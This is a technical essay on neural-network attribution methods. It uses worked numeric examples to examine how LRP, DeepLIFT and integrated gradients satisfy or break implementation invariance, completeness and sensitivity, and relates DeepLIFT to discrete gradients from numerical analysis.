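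The last rewriting concerns products. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply computed values by one another as well as by fixed weights. *AttnLRP* (2024), which adapts LRP to transformers, uses a rule that splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to x₁x₂x₃ at the values 2, 3 and 4, where the output is 24.

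If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, half of the 24 goes to x₃ and half to the product x₁x₂, where it is split equally, so x₁ and x₂ get 6 each. If the network computes x₁(x₂x₃) instead, x₁ gets 12, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Setting one feature to zero, either grouping | 24 | 24 | 24 |
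| Integrated gradients from zero, either grouping | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Setting one feature to zero satisfies the axiom but not completeness, since its three values sum to 72.

Real networks can involve the same choice of grouping. Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, multiplies three matrices Q, Kᵀ and V, and the result is the same whether we start with QKᵀ or with KᵀV. Starting with KᵀV is faster for long texts, so someone might change the grouping purely for speed.

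### The arguments for the axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues describe attribution as assigning blame or credit for an output to the input features, without mentioning neurons. Changing x₁ or x₂ has the same effect on f as on g, whatever the starting values, so those effects can't justify crediting the features differently in f than in g. The argument is convincing if you accept the description, but someone who wants to know about the process inside the network can reject that description.

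They also argue that a network often has more parameters than it needs to represent a function, so two different settings of the parameters can produce the same function. Training may arrive at either setting, depending on its random starting values. Without the axiom, the two settings could get different explanations even though they give the same predictions. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) makes a similar point about methods that detect interactions between features. One such method, by Tsang and colleagues, examines the first layer, where two equivalent networks can differ greatly.

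Taken literally, the training argument covers few real cases. Two training runs with different starting values usually produce networks whose predictions differ at least slightly, and the axiom doesn't apply to such networks.

Suppose a hospital speeds up a network that grades scans by merging its batch normalization layers into adjacent layers. Every grade stays the same, but the attribution heatmap for one patient now highlights a different part of the scan. A doctor who noticed this would have good reason to stop trusting the heatmaps.

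The axiom also lets us compare networks. If a method satisfies it, and we use the same baseline and settings for both networks, then different attributions prove that the networks compute different functions. If the method breaks it, the difference might only reflect their implementations. A developer could also exploit such a method to get a more flattering explanation, using the same trick as the cancelling pair in the image classifier, which moved most of the credit without changing any prediction.

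### Should an explanation depend on the network's structure?

Pahde and colleagues, who include Binder and Samek, two of LRP's original developers, accept that invariance is desirable from "a functional perspective". But they say that methods like LRP are based on "a message-passing point of view", in which neurons pass credit to one another, so the network's structure affects the result by design. They also cite a comparison by Montavon, another LRP researcher, in which two implementations of the same function received very different scores, and they treat this as a problem to fix.

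*Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras, Montavon and colleagues, argues for using a network's structure because a deep network is hard to explain in a single step. It notes that researchers have no commonly accepted definition of an explanation or of the axioms it must meet, and it doesn't propose one.

A single-step explanation, such as gradient × input, approximates the whole network with a linear function. The approximation needs a reference point where the output is zero. Images have thousands of dimensions and there are many such points, but only a few resemble real images. The gradients of deep networks are also noisy, a problem known as shattered gradients, which makes the heatmap noisy too.

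Neither difficulty arises for a single ReLU neuron. An active ReLU neuron is exactly linear, so a linear estimate of it has no error. LRP therefore divides credit one neuron at a time and combines the results as it works back toward the input. This takes about as long as one backward pass, and a GPU can produce hundreds of explanations per second. Samek and colleagues describe the reliance on the network's structure as the tradeoff for these advantages.

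These are good reasons to use the layers in the calculation, but they don't show that the result should depend on the layers. Backpropagation also works through the layers, yet it gives f and g the same gradients. If LRP's heatmaps really are cleaner, that might justify violating the axiom, much as speed can justify the error in a fast approximation. The word "price" suggests that Samek and colleagues see it roughly this way.

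One could go further and argue that the dependence on implementation is informative. Multiplying x₁ by x₂ first is a different computation from starting with x₂x₃, and an explanation might be meant to describe how the network computes. Such differences can matter in practice. If we delete the neuron with weight +5 from the cancelling pair we added to the two-neuron network, the output at (2, 1) drops from 12 to −3. The original network has no such neuron, so anyone who plans to prune or edit the larger network needs to know that it does.

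However, one number per input feature conveys this information poorly. Someone who sees the attributions 6, 6 and 12 can't tell whether x₃ got more credit because it has a larger effect or because the network multiplied by it last.

Most of the disagreement arises because the two sides are answering different questions. How much each feature contributed to the output is a question about the function, so the answer should be the same for f and g. But f and g take different steps to compute that function, so an explanation of those steps should differ between them. You et al. draw the same distinction between a network's functional behavior and the procedure that produces it. To find out which question someone has in mind, we can ask whether merging the batch normalization layers should change the explanation. The doctor with the scan would say no, while an engineer deciding which neurons to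 prune might say yes.

By this test, LRP's developers are mostly interested in the function. Samek and colleagues merge batch normalization into the neighbouring layers before applying LRP, and Pahde and colleagues extend this kind of rewriting, called canonization, to more complicated networks. Changing the arrangement of the layers first would make no sense if the heatmap were meant to describe that arrangement.

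### Attributions to internal neurons

Internal neurons don't fit neatly into this division, because a neuron is itself part of the implementation. People still want attributions for them. *AttnLRP* identifies neurons relevant to the text a language model generates, and the circuit-finding methods in the previous section score attention heads, neurons and connections. The axiom can't apply to these scores as it stands, because a network with a duplicated neuron has one more neuron than the original and so a longer list of attributions.

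We can also state the axiom for a single layer. Let z be the layer's activations, and split the network into a lower part that computes z = G(x) and an upper part that computes F(x) = U(z). The layer's neurons replace the input features, and U replaces the network. This version of the axiom requires the attributions of z₁, z₂ and so on to depend only on the functions G and U, not on how the network implements them.

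A method can still break this version. Suppose z₁, z₂ and z₃ have the values 2, 3 and 4, and the upper part multiplies them together. The equal-split rule gives z₁ either 6 or 12, depending on which pair is multiplied first. The neuron has the same activation and the same effect on the output in both cases, so the difference isn't due to anything about the neuron.

Integrated gradients can satisfy the restricted axiom. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* is one of the works that extend the method to internal neurons. A natural way to do it is to move the input along the straight line from the baseline, as before, and follow the activations of the layer as they change:

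attribution of zⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂U/∂zⱼ) · (dzⱼ/dα) dα

The factor dzⱼ/dα is the rate at which the activation changes along the line. The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), for the same reason that integrated gradients is complete for input features. EAP-IG attributions are not guaranteed to sum to this difference.

On the two-neuron network, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), both neurons rise steadily from 0 to 3. This gives h₁ an attribution of 3 × 3 = 9 and h₂ an attribution of 1 × 3 = 3. The rewritings have different effects on these values:

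| Version of the network | Attributions to neurons | Attributions to x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 3 | 14, −2 |
| h₁ scaled up by 10 | 9, 3 | 14, −2 |
| h₂ split into two copies | 9, 1.5, 1.5 | 14, −2 |
| Cancelling pair added | 9, 3, 15, −15 | 14, −2 |

Scaling h₁ doesn't change its attribution, because the activation changes ten times as fast but each unit of it has a tenth of the effect on the output. Splitting h₂ divides its credit between the copies. None of this violates the restricted axiom, since duplicating or adding neurons changes the functions G and U.

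The cancelling neurons get the largest attributions in the layer even though together they have no effect on the output. Their values of 15 and −15 are correct for this network, since deleting either neuron alone would change the output by that amount. But someone who ranked the neurons by attribution size and kept the top two as a summary of how F works would choose the two that could be deleted together without changing the output.

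## Why does the chain rule fail for discrete gradients?

The networks f and g from the previous section compute the same function, yet DeepLIFT gives them different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that this happens because the chain rule fails when finite differences replace derivatives. They are right about DeepLIFT, but their supporting formula is wrong as printed. The correct explanation also shows that DeepLIFT violates part (b) of the sensitivity axiom, a violation their paper does not mention.

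### How DeepLIFT passes credit backwards

DeepLIFT runs the network twice, once on the input and once on the reference, and records how much each neuron's value changes between the two runs. If a neuron outputs 5 on the input and 2 on the reference, its change is Δ = 3. DeepLIFT then divides the change in the output, Δt, among the features so that their contributions add up to Δt.

Shrikumar and colleagues do this with multipliers. The multiplier from a neuron x to a later neuron t is

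m(x → t) = (contribution of Δx to Δt) / Δx

A multiplier resembles a partial derivative, except that the change in x is finite instead of infinitely small. A feature's attribution is its change times its multiplier to the output. Two basic rules give the multiplier across a single step.

The linear rule applies to weighted sums. If y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, then Δy = w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + …, because the bias b is the same in both runs and cancels. Each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ, so its multiplier is the weight wᵢ.

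The Rescale rule covers nonlinear functions of one input, such as ReLU. If y = ReLU(z), the rule attributes all of Δy to z, and the multiplier is Δy/Δz. When Δz is close to zero, this quotient is numerically unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative instead.

To get from single steps to the whole network, Shrikumar and colleagues use what they call the chain rule for multipliers:

m(xᵢ → t) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → yⱼ) · m(yⱼ → t)

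The sum runs over the neurons yⱼ in the intermediate layer. The ordinary chain rule has the same form, so one backward pass yields the multipliers for all features. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is backpropagation with each activation function's derivative replaced by Δy/Δz.

We can try this on the one-ReLU function from the section on sensitivity, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with reference 0 and input 2. The ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the Rescale multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 1/2. The two minus signs in the formula are weights of −1, so the full multiplier is (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2. Multiplying by the change in x, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output, whereas gradient × input gave zero.

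Shrikumar and colleagues use a two-feature version equivalent to 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). The output rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). The gradient at the input is zero, and resetting either feature alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, so occlusion also assigns zero to both features. The Rescale multiplier is again 1/2, and each feature gets 1/2.

If a network ends in a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, completeness can make a feature's contribution shrink even as its value grows. Suppose the output is the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ and the reference is (0, 0), where the output is 0.5. At (50, 0) the output is almost 1 and x₁ gets a contribution of 0.5. At (100, 100) the output is still almost 1, so each feature gets only 0.25, although each is now twice as large as x₁ was before. For this reason Shrikumar and colleagues recommend attributing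 the score before the sigmoid or softmax.

With several classes, they also subtract the average contribution across classes. Adding the same number to every class's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so it shouldn't affect the explanation. The subtraction removes one way the implementation could matter. If two networks differ only because one adds the same extra weights to every class in its last layer, they give the same probabilities and, after the subtraction, the same attributions.

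### The RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule can hide a feature when positive and negative contributions cancel. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with the smaller of two numbers, computed as

min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the sum inside the ReLU rises from 0 to 2, as does the ReLU's output, so the multiplier is 1. x₁ gets 3 directly and loses 3 through the ReLU, which leaves it with 0 and gives all the credit to x₂. Integrated gradients gives the same answer because x₂ is always the smaller number along the straight path. But if x₁ had stayed at 0, raising x₂ would have done nothing, so both features arguably deserve credit.

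RevealCancel deals with this by treating the positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately. For each part, it averages the effect of adding it first and the effect of adding it after the other part. In the example, the positive part is 3 and the negative part is −1. Adding the positive part raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3 if it is added first and from 0 to 2 if it is added second, for an average effect of 2.5. Adding the negative part lowers the output by 0 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second, for an average effect of −0.5. The attributions are then 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

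To see whether this matters in a trained network, Shrikumar and colleagues simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted short patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind to. One of the network's outputs had to detect whether both patterns were present. On some sequences with both, gradient × input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule gave even a strong TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less, but RevealCancel never did. RevealCancel produced noisier scores when applied throughout the network, so they kept Rescale for the early convolutional layers, which scan the sequence for patterns, and used RevealCancel for the fully connected layer after them. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) reports that this mixture became the software's default.

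In the experiment on handwritten digits, each method selected up to 157 pixels to erase so that the network would mistake an 8 for a 3 or a 6. RevealCancel picked the most effective pixels, and replacing it with Rescale made the results worse. Erased pixels were set to their reference value, so this deletion test has the weaknesses described in the first section. The DNA experiment is better evidence because the experimenters knew which patterns they had inserted.

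### The inequality that cancels

Sundararajan and colleagues observe that the chain rule for derivatives is "essentially about implementation invariance". Suppose a network computes y from v through an intermediate value h. We can differentiate y with respect to v directly, or multiply the derivatives of the two steps. Both methods give the same result, so it doesn't matter which h the network uses.

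They say this fails for finite differences, and print an inequality. With Δ for the change between baseline and input, it is

Δy/Δv ≠ (Δy/Δh) · (Δh/Δv)

If these are ordinary numbers, Δh cancels and the two sides are equal. For example, let h = 2v + 1 and y = h², and let v go from 0 to 3. Then h goes from 1 to 7 and y from 1 to 49. The left side is 48/3 = 16, and the right side is 48/6 × 6/3 = 16.

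The quotient Δy/Δh is undefined if h ends where it started, but this doesn't make the inequality true. If y depends on v only through h, then y also ends where it started, so Δy/Δv is zero. DeepLIFT replaces the undefined quotient with a derivative and multiplies it by Δh/Δv, which is zero, so the product is also zero.

Adding neurons to each layer makes no difference if there is only one input feature. DeepLIFT is complete, so that feature must receive the entire change F(x) − F(x′), however the network computes it. The same is true of a network with many features if only one has changed. An unchanged feature has Δxᵢ = 0 and receives nothing, so the changed one receives the whole change. DeepLIFT can therefore give different attributions to equivalent networks only when at least two features differ from the baseline.

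With two or more features, v is a vector, and the printed formula is undefined because we can't divide by a vector. We need a finite-difference gradient that works in several dimensions, and numerical analysts have had one for decades.

### Many discrete gradients for one function

Discrete gradients were developed to simulate physical systems, as the title of Gonzalez's *Time integration and discrete Hamiltonian systems* reflects. A computer simulates a swinging pendulum in small time steps, and a careless method lets the pendulum's energy drift when it should stay constant. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux (1998), in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, write such systems in terms of the gradient of a conserved quantity, then replace that gradient with a discrete gradient to get a rule for computing each time step.

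A discrete gradient of F is a vector d that depends on two points, x′ and x, and meets two conditions. Kinon, Morandin and Schulze (2025), in *Discrete gradient methods for port-Hamiltonian differential-algebraic equations*, call them directionality and consistency:

d · (x − x′) = F(x) − F(x′)

d = ∇F(x) when x′ = x

The dot means multiplying matching components and adding the products. Directionality is the useful condition for simulations. If every step moves the system at right angles to d, then d · (x − x′) is zero, so the energy is exactly the same at the end of the step as at the start. *A Unified Discrete Gradient-SAV Framework for Structure-Preserving Integration* (2026) calls directionality the "discrete chain rule".

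If we define attributions as aᵢ = dᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), directionality is the same condition as completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to F(x) − F(x′). Conversely, solving this formula for dᵢ turns any complete attribution into a vector that satisfies directionality, as long as unchanged features get zero attribution.

For one variable, the only solution is the difference quotient. *A discrete gradient scheme for preserving QSR-dissipativity* (2026) explains that for several variables, the condition restricts only the component of d along the line from one point to the other. For an image with 10,000 pixels, d has 10,000 unknown components, and only one equation constrains them.

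Numerical analysts have proposed several ways to choose d, and *Higher order discrete gradient method by the discontinuous Galerkin time-stepping method* (2023) gives three of them. The mean-value discrete gradient, also called the averaged vector field, is the average of the ordinary gradient along the straight line from x′ to x. Multiplying each component by the change in its feature gives exactly the integrated gradients formula.

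Gonzalez's recipe starts with the gradient at the midpoint of the line. This usually gives slightly the wrong total, so it adds a correction in the direction of the change:

d = ∇F(midpoint) + r · (x − x′)/‖x − x′‖²

Here r is the part of F(x) − F(x′) that the midpoint gradient does not account for, and ‖x − x′‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the variables. The third recipe, by Itoh and Abe, changes the variables one at a time in a fixed order and assigns each variable the resulting change in F.

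The firm in the first section is a convenient test. Its spending, the product of an amount, a price and an exchange rate, rose by 86. Applying the three recipes to this case gives:

| Discrete gradient | Amount | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-value (integrated gradients) | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 |
| Gonzalez | 8.14 | 63.24 | 14.63 |
| Itoh–Abe, in the order of the columns | 1 | 55 | 30 |

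Each row adds up to 86, apart from rounding. All three recipes use only the function F, so they satisfy implementation invariance, but they give different results.

The two conditions don't guarantee Sensitivity(b) either. Let F = x₁³, which doesn't depend on x₂, and let both variables go from 0 to 2. At the midpoint the gradient is (3, 0), which accounts for 6 of the total change of 8. Gonzalez's correction splits the remaining 2 equally between the variables, because they changed equally. The attributions are therefore 7 and 1, so x₂ gets credit even though it doesn't affect F. Kinon and colleagues prove that one can avoid this by taking a discrete gradient for only the variables the function depends on and filling in zeros for the others, and that the result still meets both conditions.

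### Composing layers preserves the total but not the split

DeepLIFT computes a discrete gradient one layer at a time. To see what this does, split a network into a lower part z = G(x) and an upper part F = U(z). Let Dⱼᵢ be the multiplier from feature xᵢ to neuron zⱼ, and let uⱼ be the multiplier from zⱼ to the output. Suppose that each part accounts for its own changes:

Σᵢ Dⱼᵢ Δxᵢ = Δzⱼ for every j, and Σⱼ uⱼ Δzⱼ = ΔF

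The chain rule for multipliers combines them into mᵢ = Σⱼ Dⱼᵢ uⱼ. Multiplying by the changes in the features and adding gives

Σᵢ mᵢ Δxᵢ = Σⱼ uⱼ (Σᵢ Dⱼᵢ Δxᵢ) = Σⱼ uⱼ Δzⱼ = ΔF

The combined multipliers also satisfy directionality, and we can repeat the argument for any number of layers, so DeepLIFT is complete. They satisfy consistency too, at least where the derivatives exist, because the multipliers become ordinary derivatives when the two points coincide.

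In this sense the chain rule does hold for discrete gradients. Matsubara, Ishikawa and Yaguchi (2019), in *Deep Energy-Based Modeling of Discrete-Time Physics*, prove a version of it and use it to build discrete gradients of neural networks that learn the energy of a physical system. Their method uses the weights at linear layers and the difference quotient at activation functions, as DeepLIFT's linear and Rescale rules do. It takes at most twice as much computation as ordinary backpropagation.

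The argument shows that composing layers produces a discrete gradient of F, but it doesn't determine which one. When there are several features, a smooth function has many discrete gradients, and different ways of splitting it into layers can lead to different ones. Ordinary gradients don't have this problem because a smooth function has only one, so every correct split leads to it.

This happens even if we use the mean-value recipe at every step. For a product of two factors, the recipe multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's starting and final values. Matsubara and colleagues use the same product rule. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂x₃, with a baseline of zeros and the input (2, 3, 4). It first computes p = x₁x₂, which goes from 0 to 6.

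In the first product, x₁ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3 and x₂ gets 3 × 1 = 3. In the second, p gets 6 × 2 = 12 and x₃ gets 4 × 3 = 12. Passing p's credit down to x₁ and x₂ gives the attributions (6, 6, 12). If the network multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, the attributions are (12, 6, 6). In the previous section, the equal-split rule for transformers gave these same attributions, while integrated gradients gave (8, 8, 8) with either grouping.

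The results differ because p follows a different path in each calculation. When x₁ and x₂ rise steadily from zero, p rises as 6α², where α is the fraction of the path covered, so its average is 2. The layer-by-layer calculation uses only p's endpoints, 0 and 6, and treats p as rising steadily between them, which makes the average 3. It therefore gives x₃ an attribution of 4 × 3 = 12 instead of 4 × 2 = 8.

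The Rescale rule also assumes that z moves steadily from its reference value to its final value, since the quotient Δy/Δz is the activation function's average slope over that change. DeepLIFT therefore in effect applies integrated gradients to each neuron separately, using a new straight path for each. Where the layers curve the actual path, these local paths don't combine into one path for the whole network.

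Networks with one hidden layer avoid the problem. Each hidden neuron receives a weighted sum of the features, which changes at a constant rate when the features do. In these networks, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives exactly the same attributions as integrated gradients, so a violation requires at least two nonlinear layers in succession.

The other kind is a ReLU network of any depth with no biases, if the baseline is all zeros. Every neuron's value is then proportional to α, so no ReLU switches on or off as α increases. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and gradient × input therefore all give the same attributions.

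The dependence on the split hardly matters in physics simulations. Matsubara and colleagues note that a discrete gradient is "not uniquely determined", but conserving energy only requires directionality, which every discrete gradient satisfies. The split matters more in attribution because people look at the individual components. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) raises a related concern about redundant features. DeepLIFT doesn't necessarily treat them symmetrically, since its multipliers depend on the learned weights and on each feature's paths to the output.

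### Working through f and g

The two networks are f = ReLU(h) and g = ReLU(k), with the inner sums

h = ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂), k = ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)

Sundararajan and colleagues print the attributions at the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), but not the steps that lead to them. The following steps are worked out from DeepLIFT's linear and Rescale rules:

| Step | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
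| Input to the ReLU on x₁ | 0 → 3 | −1 → 2 |
| Output of that ReLU | 0 → 3 | 0 → 2 |
| Its multiplier | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 |
| Multiplier of ReLU(x₂) | 1 | 1 |
| Inner sum | −1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Output of the outer ReLU | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Its multiplier | 1/2 | 1 |
| Attribution of x₁ | 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Attribution of x₂ | 1 × (−1) × 1/2 = −0.5 | 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 |

Integrated gradients follows the straight path (3α, α). Both networks output 0 until α = 1/2 and 2α − 1 after that. Both derivatives are zero in the first half of the path, and in the second half they are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The averages are 1/2 and −1/2, and multiplying them by the changes of 3 and 1 gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. All of these values match those in Sundararajan and colleagues' paper.

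Each multiplier for g is correct for its own step, so we have to look at what happens between the endpoints. In f, both inner ReLUs grow steadily from zero, and the inner sum, h = 2α − 1, rises linearly from −1 to 1. In g, the ReLU on x₁ outputs zero until x₁ reaches 1 at α = 1/3. Until then, only x₂ affects the inner sum, which falls from 0 to −1/3. The sum then rises, crossing zero at α = 1/2 and reaching 1 at the end.

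DeepLIFT's calculation for g uses only the endpoints, 0 and 1. If k had moved steadily between them, the outer ReLU would have been active the whole time, and a multiplier of 1 would have been right. In fact it was inactive for the first half of the path. We can divide the contributions to the inner sums at that point:

| Part of the path | x₁ and x₂ to h, in f | x₁ and x₂ to k, in g |
|---|---|---|
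| First half, output stays at 0 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Second half, output rises to 1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

Only the second half affects the output, and the two networks agree there. In g, the contributions in the first half cancel, so they don't affect the endpoints of k. DeepLIFT still includes them, adding 0.5 to x₁'s credit and subtracting 0.5 from x₂'s, which accounts for the entire gap between (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1).

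In f, DeepLIFT also adds the contributions from both halves, which gives (3, −1), and then multiplies by 1/2. The result is correct only because x₁ and x₂ contributed in the same proportions in both halves. So DeepLIFT matches integrated gradients on f because of how this network happens to be arranged.

The disagreement disappears if the baseline is close enough to the input. With the baseline (2.5, 0.8), every ReLU in both networks stays active along the path, and both networks get the attributions (0.5, −0.2). Sarpong and Commey cite the result that the Rescale rule converges to integrated gradients as the change in the input shrinks. This result is of little use when comparing a photograph with a black image, because the change is large.

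RevealCancel happens to give (1.5, −0.5) for both f and g, so this pair doesn't show that it breaks the axiom. A different pair does:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1)

Both networks output x₁ − x₂ − 1 when x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 1, and zero otherwise. At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), RevealCancel attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in the first network. In the second network, the inner ReLU rises by 2, of which 2.5 comes from x₁ and −0.5 from x₂. The outer ReLU receives a single positive contribution of 2, but its output rises by only 1, so RevealCancel halves both parts to give (1.25, −0.25). The Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, so each rule passes the test that the other fails.

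### A network that always outputs zero

Sundararajan and colleagues credit DeepLIFT with avoiding the sensitivity failure of gradients. This is correct for part (a) of the sensitivity axiom, because DeepLIFT is complete and assigns zero attribution to unchanged features. Their paper introduces part (b) later and doesn't test DeepLIFT against it.

The attributions of f and g provide such a test, although the paper doesn't draw the conclusion. We place the two networks side by side and subtract the output of g from the output of f. The combined network outputs zero for every input, so it depends on neither feature, and Sensitivity(b) requires both attributions to be zero. At the final subtraction DeepLIFT applies the linear rule with weights of 1 and −1, so it subtracts one set of attributions from the other:

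(1.5, −0.5) − (2, −1) = (−0.5, 0.5)

The two attributions add up to zero, as completeness requires, but neither of them is zero. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule therefore violates Sensitivity(b).

Under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, any violation of implementation invariance implies a violation of Sensitivity(b), and vice versa. If DeepLIFT gives different attributions to two equivalent networks, subtracting one network from the other produces a network that always outputs zero but still gets nonzero attributions. Conversely, suppose DeepLIFT gives nonzero attribution to a feature that can't affect a network's output. We can fix that feature at its baseline value and fold it into the biases, which leaves an equivalent network with no connection to the feature. DeepLIFT gives the feature zero attribution in the new network, so the two equivalent networks get different attributions.

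This matters because people can disagree about implementation invariance, but it is much harder to defend giving credit to a feature that has no effect on the output.

We can also make the error as large as we like. Adding c copies of f − g to the network f leaves its function unchanged, because we are adding zero. But the DeepLIFT attributions become

(1.5 − 0.5c, −0.5 + 0.5c)

With c = 3, the attributions are (0, 1), which gives x₂ all the credit for the prediction, although raising x₂ can never increase the output. With c = 100, they are (−48.5, 49.5). They always add up to 1, so a completeness check would not detect the problem. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* warns that DeepLIFT could give "slightly different results" for equivalent networks, but the rules don't limit how large the difference can be.

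## Which rules of layer-wise relevance propagation break the axioms?

Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP, like DeepLIFT, breaks implementation invariance. But Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, point out that on ReLU networks, LRP without numerical safeguards reduces to gradient × input, which satisfies the axiom. Both claims can be right because LRP is a family of rules. Whether the simplest rule satisfies the axiom depends on whether it assigns a share of the relevance to a neuron's bias.

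### How LRP divides the score

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm. They call credit "relevance" and set the output neuron's relevance to the score F(x). Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, and a neuron that feeds several others adds up what it receives from them. Total relevance must stay the same from layer to layer.

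Many divisions meet this constraint, including some bad ones. For a linear classifier, one could divide the score in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's contribution. The shares would add up to the score, but they would all have the same sign as the score, so no feature could count as evidence against the prediction.

The basic rule keeps the signs. A neuron j with output xⱼ and a connection of weight wⱼₖ to neuron k contributes zⱼₖ = xⱼwⱼₖ to the sum zₖ inside k. The rule divides the relevance of k in the same proportions:

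Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

On the two-neuron network from the first section, with the input (2, 1), the score is 12. Neuron h₁ contributes 9 and h₂ contributes 3, so these are their relevances. The sum inside h₁ is 4 − 1 = 3, so x₁ gets 4/3 of h₁'s relevance, or 12, and x₂ gets −1/3 of it, or −3. The sum inside h₂ is 2 + 1 = 3, so x₁ gets another 2 and x₂ another 1. The attributions are therefore 14 and −2, the same as for gradient × input.

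### Who gets the bias's share?

That network has no biases. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 3 and −1 and has a bias of −1. The divisor zₖ could be 2, the sum of the contributions, or 1, the sum including the bias. Bach and colleagues use the first in their introductory example and the second in their formula for neural networks. When zₖ includes the bias, a fraction bₖ/zₖ of the relevance goes to the bias and never reaches the features.

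The neuron just described is the outer one in the network f at the input (3, 1). The values below come from applying both versions of the basic rule to f and g by hand:

| Step | f, bias left out | f, bias included | g, bias left out | g, bias included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divisor in the outer neuron | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Relevance of the ReLU on x₁ | 3/2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
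| Share of it that x₁ receives | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/2 |
| Attribution of x₁ | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Attribution of x₂ | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With the bias left out, f gets (1.5, −0.5) and g gets (2, −1), the same values as DeepLIFT. With the bias included, both networks get (3, −1), which is gradient × input. So the basic rule gives f and g different attributions, as Sundararajan and colleagues report for LRP, only if the bias is left out.

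When the rule includes the bias, the attributions don't add up to the score. They are 3 and −1, which sum to 2, but the score is 1. The rule assigns the remaining −1 to the bias, which is in the outer neuron of f and the inner neuron of g. Leaving the bias out makes the attributions add up to the score, but they then depend on where the bias is in the network.

Sarpong and Commey write that LRP satisfies completeness by construction and that its standard rules are implementation-invariant on certain families of architectures. Their formula for the basic rule leaves out the bias, so f and g are counterexamples to invariance. Neither version of the basic rule satisfies both completeness and implementation invariance on networks with biases, though the two versions are identical when there are no biases.

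Bach and colleagues mention a compromise, redistributing the bias's relevance among the neuron's inputs. If the inputs share it equally, the attributions again sum to the correct total, but they are (2.5, −1.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. An unused feature can also receive credit. If F = x₁ + 1 and x₂ has a connection of weight zero, x₂ still gets half of the bias.

### LRP as backpropagation with a different slope

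Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of the match with gradient × input. They show that LRP, like DeepLIFT in the previous section, is backpropagation with a different slope at each nonlinear function. For an activation function φ and a neuron whose sum is z at the input and z′ at the baseline, the slopes are:

| Method | Slope used at each activation function | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
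| Gradient × input | φ′(z) | xᵢ |
| LRP, basic rule with the bias included | φ(z)/z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (φ(z) − φ(z′))/(z − z′) | xᵢ − xᵢ′ |

The second method is called ε-LRP, after a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. The proof assumes that ε is negligible and that biases receive their share of the relevance, so it doesn't cover the version that gives f and g different attributions. One practical benefit is that a programmer can compute LRP or DeepLIFT by overriding the derivative of the activation function in standard software.

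For an active ReLU, φ(z)/z is z/z = 1, and for an inactive one it is 0/z = 0. These ratios equal the ReLU's derivatives, so LRP and gradient × input give the same attributions on every ReLU network. LRP also gives the same attributions as DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and φ(0) = 0, because every z′ is then zero.

LRP can behave quite differently with other activation functions. If φ(0) = 0, as with tanh, the ratio φ(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z. But the sigmoid outputs 0.5 at z = 0. At z = 0.01 it outputs 0.5025, so the ratio is about 50, while the true slope there is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues trained digit classifiers with four activation functions, all about 98% or 99% accurate. LRP did not produce meaningful attributions for the networks with sigmoid or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is also above zero at z = 0. LRP concentrated the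 credit on a few pixels, and they suspect very large ratios are the reason.

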